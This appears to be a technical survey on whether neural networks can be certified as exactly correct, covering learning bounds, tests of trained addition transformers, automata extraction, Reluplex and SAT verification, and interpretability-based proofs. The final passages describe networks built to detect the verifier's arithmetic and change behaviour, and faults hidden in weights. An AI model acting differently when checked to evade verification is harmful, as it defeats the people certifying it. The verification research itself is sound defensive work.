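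Labels for intermediate steps can remove the difficulty even when the parity uses many bits. Suppose each example also shows the running parity after each position, counting only the chosen bits. The running parity changes at position i on half of all random inputs if bit i is one of the chosen bits, and never changes there otherwise. Estimating how often it changes at each position, to within less than a quarter, therefore reveals the whole subset. For 100 bits this takes 100 statistical queries. However, whoever supplies these labels must already know which bits the parity uses.

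### Almost right and exactly right

For other tasks, training easily reaches a low error rate, but the last errors are hard to remove. György and colleagues prove a lower bound for symmetric learners, whose results don't depend on certain arbitrary choices in how the data are presented. Ordinary fully connected networks with the usual random initial weights have two such symmetries. Reordering the input bits in all the training data reorders the learned function's inputs in the same way, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 swaps its outputs.

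If applying a symmetry to the target gives a function that disagrees with it on a fraction γ of inputs, and the distribution of inputs has the same symmetry, then a symmetric learner with fewer than 1/(2γ) examples fails to return the target with probability at least 1/4. This follows from the earlier bound for general learners, because a symmetric learner is equally likely to succeed on both functions. The new bound applies to a particular target, whereas the earlier one shows only that some function in a class is hard to learn.

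Suppose a learner's target is the function that outputs 1 when a is at least b. Exchanging the bits of a and b and then swapping the labels gives the function that outputs 1 when a is strictly larger than b. For 32-bit numbers, the two functions disagree only when a equals b, which is one pair in 2^32, so a symmetric learner needs at least 2^31 uniformly random examples to reach the target reliably. Transformers distinguish between input positions, but their design doesn't favor 0 or 1. Swapping 0s and 1s throughout the input also reverses the comparison, so György and colleagues expect a similar bound for transformers.

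The theorem is nearly uninformative about parities. Its bound is at most one example, because reordering the bits of a parity gives either the same parity or one that disagrees with it on half of all inputs, and swapping the labels gives a function that disagrees everywhere. Parity is hard for gradient training because no other parity predicts it better than chance, whereas the difficulty in learning comparison exactly is that a very similar function agrees with it on almost every input.

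Most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the right answer. For a correct yes-or-no answer with score z, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which stays positive however large z gets. Training therefore keeps changing the weights even after the model gets every training example right. For a linear classifier on separable data, the weights slowly approach the maximum-margin solution.

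György and colleagues simulated this for the comparison task with a small training set chosen so that the maximum-margin solution is exactly right. They had to plot training time on an exponential scale to show when the classifier became exact. They suggest that larger steps might help, but it is unclear whether this would work for language models.

Continued training can also ruin an exact solution. György and colleagues cite work by Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights so that it solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, then found that further next-token training on instances of the same problem could destroy the solution. The comparison task shows how this can happen. For most training sets, the maximum-margin solution is not the target, so a classifier that starts at the target will drift away from it even though all its training examples are correct.

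### Exact arithmetic from carefully designed examples

Exact learning is possible when the developer controls how the task is presented. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves this for binary addition, binary multiplication, rearranging bits, and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative". Repeating that instruction can carry out any computation.

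The usual method of addition can be broken into small rules. Each rule takes a few bits, such as one digit from each number, and gives the resulting digit and carry. The network learns these rules one at a time from examples called templates. To add two numbers, it applies all the matching rules at once, rounds its outputs to bits, and uses the result as its next input. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes at most 20 rounds. The training set has 40 examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs of 10-bit numbers.

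The proof relies on encoding the templates as orthogonal vectors, which limits how much learning one rule interferes with learning another. It applies to two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width, where the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how training on one input affects the output on another, stays fixed during training. In this limit, the trained output on each input has a Gaussian distribution over random initial weights, and the sign of its mean gives the correct bit. Averaging the outputs of enough separately trained networks and then rounding therefore gives the correct bit with high probability.

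The proof of exactness covers only idealised networks and a procedure that already contains the algorithm's structure. The developer has to know how to divide addition into steps, encode those steps and run the loop. The 40 templates are a training set for this particular method, not a set of tests that certifies addition.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, obtain strong results with trained finite networks but do not prove that the networks are exact. Their model moves around a grid on which the numbers are written. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves by at most one cell. It learns from records of another program doing the arithmetic, which show every symbol the program reads and writes and every move it makes, but not its internal state. The grid stores the digits, so the network needs to learn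 only a fixed set of rules, whatever the length of the numbers.

The model updates its internal state by multiplying that state by a matrix that depends on the symbol it reads. For each task, Papazov and colleagues gave the internal state as many dimensions as the original program had states, from 12 for binary addition to 108 for decimal multiplication. The table shows how far their best models worked without an error.

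| Task | Training examples | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

They stopped at these lengths because longer calculations didn't fit in their graphics processor's memory. At each maximum length, the test used five random pairs of that length, five random pairs of at most that length, and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit. They included the repeated digits because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had handled random numbers of 2,000 digits but failed on much shorter numbers with regular patterns.

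For binary numbers, this makes only 14 pairs, but adding two 3,850-digit numbers takes about 30 million steps, so an error in a commonly used rule would almost certainly show up. The tests could still miss an error that depends on a rare pattern of digits, or one caused by rounding that builds up over a longer calculation.

Papazov and colleagues rely on testing because, as they point out, no general method can decide whether two such agents behave the same way. In principle, one could decide whether the trained controller and the original program meet a stricter condition, responding identically to every possible sequence of symbols, because both have finitely many states. But with 12 dimensions and 32-bit numbers, the controller for binary addition could have up to 2^384 states, far too many for the automata-testing methods described earlier.

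*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains similar agents on arithmetic and on simulating Turing machines. One measure of success is the length at which a model predicts every action correctly on ten random pairs of numbers. A model that failed on 5% of pairs at that length would pass this test about 60% of the time.

### Near-perfect accuracy on ten-bit parity

TabPFN-v2 is a transformer, trained in advance on artificial data sets, that predicts labels in small tables of data. To make predictions on a new data set, it reads the labelled examples as part of its input and doesn't change its weights. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave it 127 labelled examples of ten-bit parity, and it predicted the answers on new inputs with more than 99% accuracy. The statistical-query argument doesn't rule this out, because TabPFN-v2 reads the individual examples and there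 are only 1,024 parities on ten bits.

If the 127 inputs are chosen at random, they almost certainly form a certificate among parities, so a learner that always returned a parity fitting them would make no mistakes. If TabPFN-v2 fits all 127 labels and still makes a mistake on another input, the function it computes from those examples is therefore not a parity.

The 99% figure is also an average over 1,024 different functions. McCarter held out each of the 1,024 inputs in turn, gave TabPFN-v2 127 of the other inputs as examples, and tested it only on the held-out input. Each set of examples defines a different function, so each function was tested on only one new input. An average error of 1% could mean that every function errs on about 1% of new inputs, or that 98% of the functions are perfect and the other 2% do no better than chance. Checking whether one of these functions equals the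 parity would require keeping its 127 examples fixed and testing it on all 1,024 inputs.

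## Experiments on trained networks that pass long tests

The proofs about spare gates and attention heads do not show whether ordinary training produces networks that are wrong on only a few inputs. To find out, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to recognise correct additions and examined 450 that had passed two long checks without an error.

### Recognising correct additions

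The input is two n-bit numbers, a and b, and a proposed sum z of n + 1 bits. The model should accept if z = a + b and reject otherwise. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis used numbers of 8, 10 and 12 bits, and four-layer transformers with about 205,000 parameters.

The models were trained on more than yes-or-no labels. For each column of the addition, a model also learned to predict the sum of the two digits, that sum plus the incoming carry, the outgoing carry, and the answer bit. In 011 + 001, for example, the digits in the rightmost column add up to 2, so the answer bit is 0 and the outgoing carry is 1. The digits in the next column add up to 1, or 2 with the carry, so the answer bit is again 0 and the outgoing carry is 1. The model made these predictions without seeing z, then compared its answer with z. After training, it received only a, b and z.

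The held-out test used a quarter of all pairs (a, b). For each pair, the data contain the correct sum and the n + 1 wrong sums that differ from it in one bit. A model was accepted for the held-out test only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, one drawn from the training pairs and one from separate validation pairs. For 10-bit numbers, each check covered 20,000 pairs, or 240,000 examples. The table shows the results for the 150 accepted models at each length.

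| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the held-out test | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Models with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median errors among those models | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Most errors by one model | 2 | 29 | 292 |
| Fewest examples that expose all faulty models | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The errors that the theory allows occur in ordinary training, although most models made none on the held-out test. The faulty models were rarely wrong. A 10-bit model with five errors is wrong on about one test example in 630,000, so it would pass a check of 240,000 similar examples about two times in three. It also had many chances to pass, because Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ran the same two checks every 500 training steps.

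The share of faulty models rose from under 1% at 8 bits to 29% at 12 bits, because longer numbers give a model many more opportunities to make at least one error. Yet the typical error rate of a faulty model fell. At 12 bits, the median faulty model is wrong on only about one test example in 3.8 million.

### How hard the errors are to find

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models fail on the same held-out example, so exposing all ten takes exactly ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models have error sets that don't overlap with one another, and 40 well-chosen examples expose all 44.

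However, a tester can choose these examples only after finding the errors. Suppose the tester instead draws m examples at random, without repetition, from a test of N examples. If a model has e errors in the test, the sample misses all of them with probability

C(N − e, m) / C(N, m) ≈ (1 − m/N)^e

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m examples from N. With a single error, the chance of catching the model is just m/N, so a 95% chance requires 95% of the test, or 2,988,442 examples at 10 bits. A model with five errors requires about 1.4 million, and the one with 29 errors about 309,000. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten models with the same sample, the tester needs 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 examples. This total is so high mainly because of the models with the fewest errors.

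Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tried a narrower test. For each pair, it contains only the correct sum and the three wrong sums made by changing one of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, it keeps a third of the examples and 65 of the 72 errors. At 12 bits, it keeps two-sevenths of the examples and 2,011 of the 2,515 inputs on which at least one model fails. Errors are nearly three times as common in the narrower test as in the full one.

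The narrower test helps, but random sampling can still require many examples. Some 10-bit models make only one error in it, so a 95% chance of catching such a model requires sampling nearly a million of the test's 1,048,576 examples. One faulty 12-bit model makes no errors in the narrower test, so even running all of it would not expose the fault.

The faulty circuits that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis built by hand for the same task are much easier to catch. Two threshold gates can recognise correct additions. The first gate, q, outputs 1 if z is larger than a + b, and the output gate accepts if

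z − a − b − 2^(n+1) · q ≥ 0

The score is 0 when the sum is right and negative when it is too small or too large. A third gate can make the circuit accept every input in which a equals one particular number. For 10-bit numbers this gives 1,024 faulty circuits, no two of which fail on the same input, so exposing them all takes at least 1,024 tests. But each circuit is wrong on about one input in 1,024, so about 10,200 random inputs have a 95% chance of exposing them all. Random tests are less likely to expose the trained models' errors because those errors are so rare.

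### Whether training favours a few common mistakes

Training could make certification easier by making faulty models rare or by making them fail on the same inputs. In this experiment, faulty models were fairly rare at 8 and 10 bits but not at 12, and they shared few errors. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models failed on the same held-out input, so testing one of them on every held-out input that the other nine got wrong would not have exposed it.

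This is weaker evidence against common mistakes than it seems. The ten models make only 72 errors on a test of over three million examples, so their errors would almost certainly not overlap even if they were random. At 12 bits, there would be only about a 5% chance that any two of about 2,500 randomly placed errors coincided, yet several of the models share errors. Errors are also more common in the narrower test. So training seems to favour certain mistakes, but not strongly enough for a short list of past failures to catch the next faulty model.

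The acceptance checks probably contribute to this. A mistake that affected many inputs would have shown up in the checks, so the faulty models that passed are the ones with rare errors.

Models can share a mistake when their training data leave out a whole kind of example. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained three small transformers to recognise strings of all ones, but gave them only valid strings. All three accepted every string as valid. A single test containing a 0 would reveal the error in all three, and a tester who knew the training data would think of it immediately. The addition models had no such obvious gap in their training data.

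The addition experiment therefore gives only limited support to the idea that training bias keeps certificates small. It doesn't refute the idea, because three short lengths can't show how certificate size grows, and larger models or other training methods may behave differently.

It also doesn't establish that any of the models is exact. At 10 bits, the held-out test covers less than 0.15% of the roughly 2.1 billion possible inputs. It leaves out the pairs used for training and validation, and every proposed sum with more than one wrong bit. Sums with several wrong bits are probably easier to reject, since the model compares z with its own answer bit by bit. Still, a model with a perfect held-out score could be wrong on other inputs, and models whose errors on this test don't overlap could share errors outside it.

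### Logic problems from two generators

A test drawn from one source can also miss errors that are common in another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed this with BERT, an early transformer language model. Each problem lists some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "If smart, evil", and asks whether a given statement follows. The standard solution, forward chaining, applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem in their class, which proves the network is large enough for the task.

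They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. The rule-priority generator picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The label-priority generator decides which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in the class, and the correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on which generator produced it. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the hardest problems, which take six steps of reasoning.

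| Training problems | Accuracy on rule-priority problems | Accuracy on label-priority problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | 69.2% | 99.0% |

Training on a mixture of both raised accuracy on the mixture to 95.6%, but accuracy fell to 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered label-priority generator. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical patterns. For example, adding rules can only make more statements provable, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "true". A model that counts rules can therefore beat chance without reasoning. They argue that there are far too many such patterns to remove them all from the training data.

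György and colleagues got much better results by training a transformer to write out each step of forward chaining before answering. They trained it only on rule-priority problems, and it scored 1.0 on those and 0.999 on label-priority problems. Their problems had at most 20 different statements and 40 rules, compared with 30 and 120 for Zhang and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a model they trained on the same problems without the written steps did much worse.

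The test had 2,048 problems, so a score of 0.999 means at most about three wrong answers. Even one wrong answer proves the model isn't exact. The perfect score on rule-priority problems proves much less, because a model that errs on one problem in a thousand would get 2,048 in a row right about 13% of the time. The true error rate could be the same for both generators.

### Automata extracted from trained networks

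A tester can also search for errors by building an automaton, a simpler machine that imitates the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this with Angluin's L* method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and stores what it has read in a list of numbers called its hidden state. The tester can answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but has no direct way to check whether the network is equivalent to a proposed automaton.

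Weiss and colleagues approximate that answer by dividing the possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state of a second automaton. They then look for a string on which this automaton and the one L* produced disagree, and run the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong about the string, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise its automaton. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, because the method checks each string against the network's output.

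Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network, which checked whether parentheses were balanced, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that it accepted. They call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

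In an earlier example, Gorman and Sproat (2016) trained a network to turn digits into words. It made no errors on 2.2 million development examples but made occasional errors on a separate test set of 240,000. Even one error per 240,000 examples would mean about nine in 2.2 million, so probably either the two sets differed or the developers had used the development set to select the network.

Extraction is better at finding errors than at ruling them out. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on seven small standard languages, and for each one the method returned the correct automaton in under two seconds and accepted it as equivalent to the network. For at least one network this was wrong, because it had scored only 99.94% on its development set and so didn't compute the target. When a network has learned a complicated wrong rule, the method finds counterexamples quickly but may never produce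 an automaton that describes the network well. For the email network, it had built a 134-state automaton after about three minutes, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

Transformers don't have a hidden state that they update after each symbol, so Adriaensen and Maene extracted automata from the activations just before the output. They trained transformers on running parity with strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. On average, the models gave correct answers for only about the first 17 symbols, and by the end of the string they did no better than chance. Yet for two of the three models, extraction returned the correct parity automaton, presumably because the procedure compared the automaton with the model only on short strings. A tester who looked only at the extracted automaton would wrongly conclude that these two transformers had learned parity.

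*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network rather than directly from the transformer. The extracted automata agree almost perfectly with transformers that have learned their language, but only about 90% of the time with those that have learned it imperfectly. Adriaensen and Maene object that such an automaton describes the recurrent network's states, which may differ from the transformer's.

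In some cases an extracted automaton would match the network exactly. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that compute running parity, and treats each list of activations as a state. If two strings leave a network with exactly the same activations, it will give the same answers from then on if both strings continue the same way. A network that used two lists of activations for running parity, and switched between them at every 1, would therefore be correct at every length. If the activations are only nearly the same, the differences could grow over a long string and change the answer.

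A proof about an extracted automaton therefore doesn't automatically apply to the network. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) makes this point about register automata, which can also store values from the input. Even if such an automaton provably keeps the same answer under small changes to an input, the network may not. The extracted automaton can also be a poor match for the network. On one of the languages that require counting, the automaton was only 79.0% accurate, while the networks scored at least 97.75% on every artificial benchmark.

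A developer can avoid this problem by running the extracted machine instead of the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* extracts finite-state machines from its trained agents and proves that these machines correctly add and multiply binary and decimal numbers of any length. Another agent, trained on 75 recorded runs of five programs, yields a machine that can simulate any Turing machine. To extend these proofs to the neural agents, the paper has to assume that the agents' internal states stay stable however long the calculation runs, which it supports with experiments.

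## Certificates that use the network's weights

At 10 bits, a tester could check whether one of the addition models is exact by running every input. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) pairs of 10-bit numbers, but the task that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis used also includes an 11-bit proposed sum, so there are 2^31 inputs, about 2.1 billion. A transformer with 205,000 parameters needs roughly 13 million arithmetic operations per input, so a graphics processor that does ten trillion operations a second could run all the inputs in about 45 minutes. Exhaustive evaluation requires no class assumption or access to the weights.

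The table shows how quickly this becomes impossible when the task is simply to add two numbers.

| Bits in each number | Pairs to test | Time at a million a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 million | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 24 | 281 trillion | 9 years | 3 days |
| 28 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years | 2.3 years |
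| 32 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years | 585 years |

Enumeration stops being practical between 20 and 28 input bits, depending on the hardware. Recognising correct sums of 32-bit numbers involves 97 input bits, which gives 2^97 possible inputs, or about 1.6 × 10^29.

### Replacing tests with facts about the weights

The weights determine which function the model computes, so someone who can read them doesn't need the class assumption. The black-box lower bounds don't apply either, because they come from counting wrong functions that fit the same answers, and anyone with the weights can tell those functions apart.

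For example, suppose the ReLU network described earlier computes the parity of all 100 input bits. Every hidden unit gives all the bits the same weight, so the output depends only on the number of ones, which is between 0 and 100. If the network is correct on one input for each of these 101 counts, it is correct on all 2^100 inputs. A parity certificate would need about as many tests, but it would also rely on the assumption that the network computes some parity function.

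The proof covers only those particular weights, so one more training step would invalidate it. It also needs a precise definition of the right answer, and someone has to find the structure that makes the proof short. Training would almost never produce 100 exactly equal weights. If they were only nearly equal, the output would depend on more than the count, and the proof would also have to bound the effect of the differences.

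### Constraint solving on ReLU networks

A constraint solver can search for errors without anyone understanding the network first. Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe such a solver for networks of ReLU units in *Reluplex* (2017). The user specifies a violation of some property, such as an input in a given range that produces an output above a given limit. The solver either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

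The weights give linear equations, which standard methods handle well. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out, with the condition

f = max(0, b)

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden units. The value going into the first unit is x, the value going into the second is −x, and the output is f₁ + f₂. Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and repairs one violation at a time:

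1. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal f₁ + f₂, so the solver raises f₁ to 0.5.
3. Now f₁ is 0.5 but b₁ is still 0, so the solver raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. Since b₁ equals x and b₂ equals −x, the solver sets x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5.

All the conditions now hold, so x = 0.5 is the answer. If we instead ask for an output of at least 1.5, the solver can use bounds to show that no input works. For x between 0 and 1, b₂ is never positive, so f₂ is always 0. Since f₁ is at most 1, the output can't reach 1.5 for any of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

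When repairs and bounds are not enough, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on (b ≥ 0) and one with it off (b ≤ 0). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy to solve. But n units have 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Reluplex therefore splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others.

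We can also pose the zero-error question as one of these queries. We encode the model alongside a second network that is known to compute the target, and ask whether any input makes their outputs differ. Katz and colleagues similarly used two copies of one network to check whether a small change to any input could greatly change the output. They could rule this out only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of units and the query covers the whole input space.

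### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. They prove it is as hard as any problem in NP by turning 3-SAT into a question about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations). The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal.

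Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit is enough to compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value y that is 1 if at least one of the clause's literals is true and 0 if none is. It computes the negation of a variable x as 1 − x, and its output is the sum of the y values. With n clauses, the output can reach n if and only if the formula has a solution. If the inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, two more units for each variable can force them to be 0 or 1, for example by requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½.

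If a network makes an error, the input it gets wrong is a short proof of the error. No known method gives every correct network a short proof that it makes no errors, and most experts doubt that such a method exists. In practice, a solver's proof may contain a very large number of cases.

### What solvers have proved

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units. It took five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Earlier certification of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out errors between the simulated points.

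| Property | Networks tested | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (second version) | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
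| Never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

Checking the first property took about 1.5 million case splits. The counterexample in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The proved properties exclude certain serious mistakes, but each covers only part of the input space, and none implies that a network gives the right instruction everywhere.

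Reluplex solved all eight of a set of simpler queries within a four-hour limit, while the best of the general-purpose solvers of 2017 solved three. Among later extensions, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to the convolutional networks used for images. Newer solvers can also handle far more than 300 units when the query covers only a small region around one input, because most units stay either on or off throughout that region. A proof of zero error has to cover the whole input space, where far fewer units have a fixed state, so a solver that handles a large network on small regions may still fail to prove that the network is exact.

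### Binarised networks

The problem becomes purely logical for binarised networks, whose weights and activations can only be 1 or −1. Each unit works like a threshold gate, so it only has to count how many inputs match their weights. For example, if the weights are 1, −1 and 1 and the cut-off is 1, the unit outputs 1 when at least two of these conditions hold: the first input is 1, the second is −1, and the third is 1.

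Each unit therefore becomes a logical constraint of the form "at least k of these conditions hold", and the whole network becomes a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, can then look for a counterexample. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* presents its encoding as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) adds techniques used to verify computer chips and reports that the method scales to thousands of inputs and units.

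Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, instead use a solver for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They test it on networks for handwritten digits and for aircraft collision avoidance. Binarised networks are harder to train and tend to be slightly less accurate, but Lazarus and Kochenderfer suggest that faster verification may be worth these drawbacks. Large networks are still difficult to verify, so *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* proposes changing the architecture and the training to produce networks that are easier for a solver to verify.

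### Translating a network into a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram represents the whole function, so we can use it to answer many questions, whereas a SAT solver answers one at a time. To evaluate the function on an input, we start at the top node, check the input bit at that node, follow the arrow for its value, and repeat until we reach an output. If the bits are checked in a fixed order, each function has exactly one diagram with no redundant nodes.

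We can therefore test for zero error by building the model's diagram and comparing it with the target's. The diagram for the parity of 64 bits has only 127 decision nodes, because after each bit it just needs to record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A model with the same diagram is right on all 2^64 inputs. If the diagrams differ, we can combine them into a third that outputs 1 wherever the two functions disagree, and use it to count exactly how many inputs the model gets wrong.

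The hard part is building the model's diagram. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds a diagram for each unit, then combines these diagrams layer by layer. The diagram for a unit that checks whether at least k of n conditions hold needs up to k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is 30 for five of ten conditions and 154,056 for 392 of 784. The combined diagram can grow exponentially. Its size depends heavily on the order in which it checks the bits, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

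An earlier method learns the diagram with queries, in the style of Angluin. Unlike the methods that extract automata from recurrent networks, it answers equivalence queries exactly, because a SAT solver searches for an input on which the proposed diagram and the network disagree. The learner therefore stops only when the diagram matches the network on every input in the chosen region. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the method was limited to toy networks with about 64 inputs and 5 hidden units.

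The paper's own method handles networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, and it counts errors 5 to 1,340 times faster than an approximate method based on SAT solving. It also works on a chosen region, such as all the images that differ from a given one in a few pixels, which is much easier to cover than the full 784-bit space of 2^784 inputs.

### Compact proofs from understanding a transformer

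These solvers use the weights without anyone working out what algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies whether understanding the network leads to shorter proofs.

In one experiment, 151 small transformers were trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so every input could be run to find each model's true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. Sequences of four were chosen because they were the longest for which testing every input was feasible.

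In every model, a single attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention on it by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes a lower bound on accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. For any part of the model that the explanation leaves out, the program uses the largest reduction in accuracy that the part could cause. The bound is therefore valid even if the explanation is wrong or a malicious developer has hidden a fault in the weights, though either can make it low.

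The "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, it checks simpler sequences that also end in 30 and have 50 as their largest number, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. Gross and colleagues use the fact that the attention head averages what it copies to show that if the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, while exhaustive evaluation multiplies the number of inputs by 64 for every number added to the sequence.

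Faster proofs use more of the explanation. For instance, they treat the attention on a number as if it depended only on the number's size, which is almost true. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Faster than cubic, best group | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same without one correction | 34.9% | 2^21 |
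| A cruder approximation of one component | 0.0003% | 2^21 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, but it can't guarantee the right answer on about 787,000 sequences. The average model gets only about 13,400 sequences wrong. The proof in the last row guarantees the right answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A proof that a model makes no errors would have to guarantee an accuracy above 1 − 1/16,777,216.

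Much of the lost accuracy comes from treating connected parts of the model as if they were independent. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 100. The score is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −100. The correction in the table recovers some of this loss by moving the shared variation into one of the two parts before finding the minimums.

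Gross and colleagues consider small unexplained errors the main obstacle. One important matrix in these models is the product of four others, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But if the proof approximates the four matrices separately, it must allow for their errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would be more serious in larger models than in these one-layer transformers.

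*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a higher bound from a shorter proof. A proof can be useful for this purpose even if its bound is far below 100%.

### The proof and the running program

Many of these proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a result can depend on the order of the calculations. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. If a unit outputs 1 only when this total is at least 1, its output depends on the order.

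Rounding can affect the solver as well as the network. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and reset its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make verifiers wrong in practice. They took a trained network that a solver had supposedly proved robust and efficiently found inputs that disproved the claim. They also built networks that made a second type of verifier, which uses approximate bounds, give wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must account for rounding in both the network and the verifier itself, either by modeling it exactly or by allowing a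 safety margin.

A verifier can control its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a correct bound on a network's exact real-number output need not hold for the program's output, especially if the order of operations varies between runs. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks resemble the deceivers with one extra gate, except that the trigger is the computer rather than the input. Szász and colleagues also argue that proofs about the deployed program are much harder to compute.

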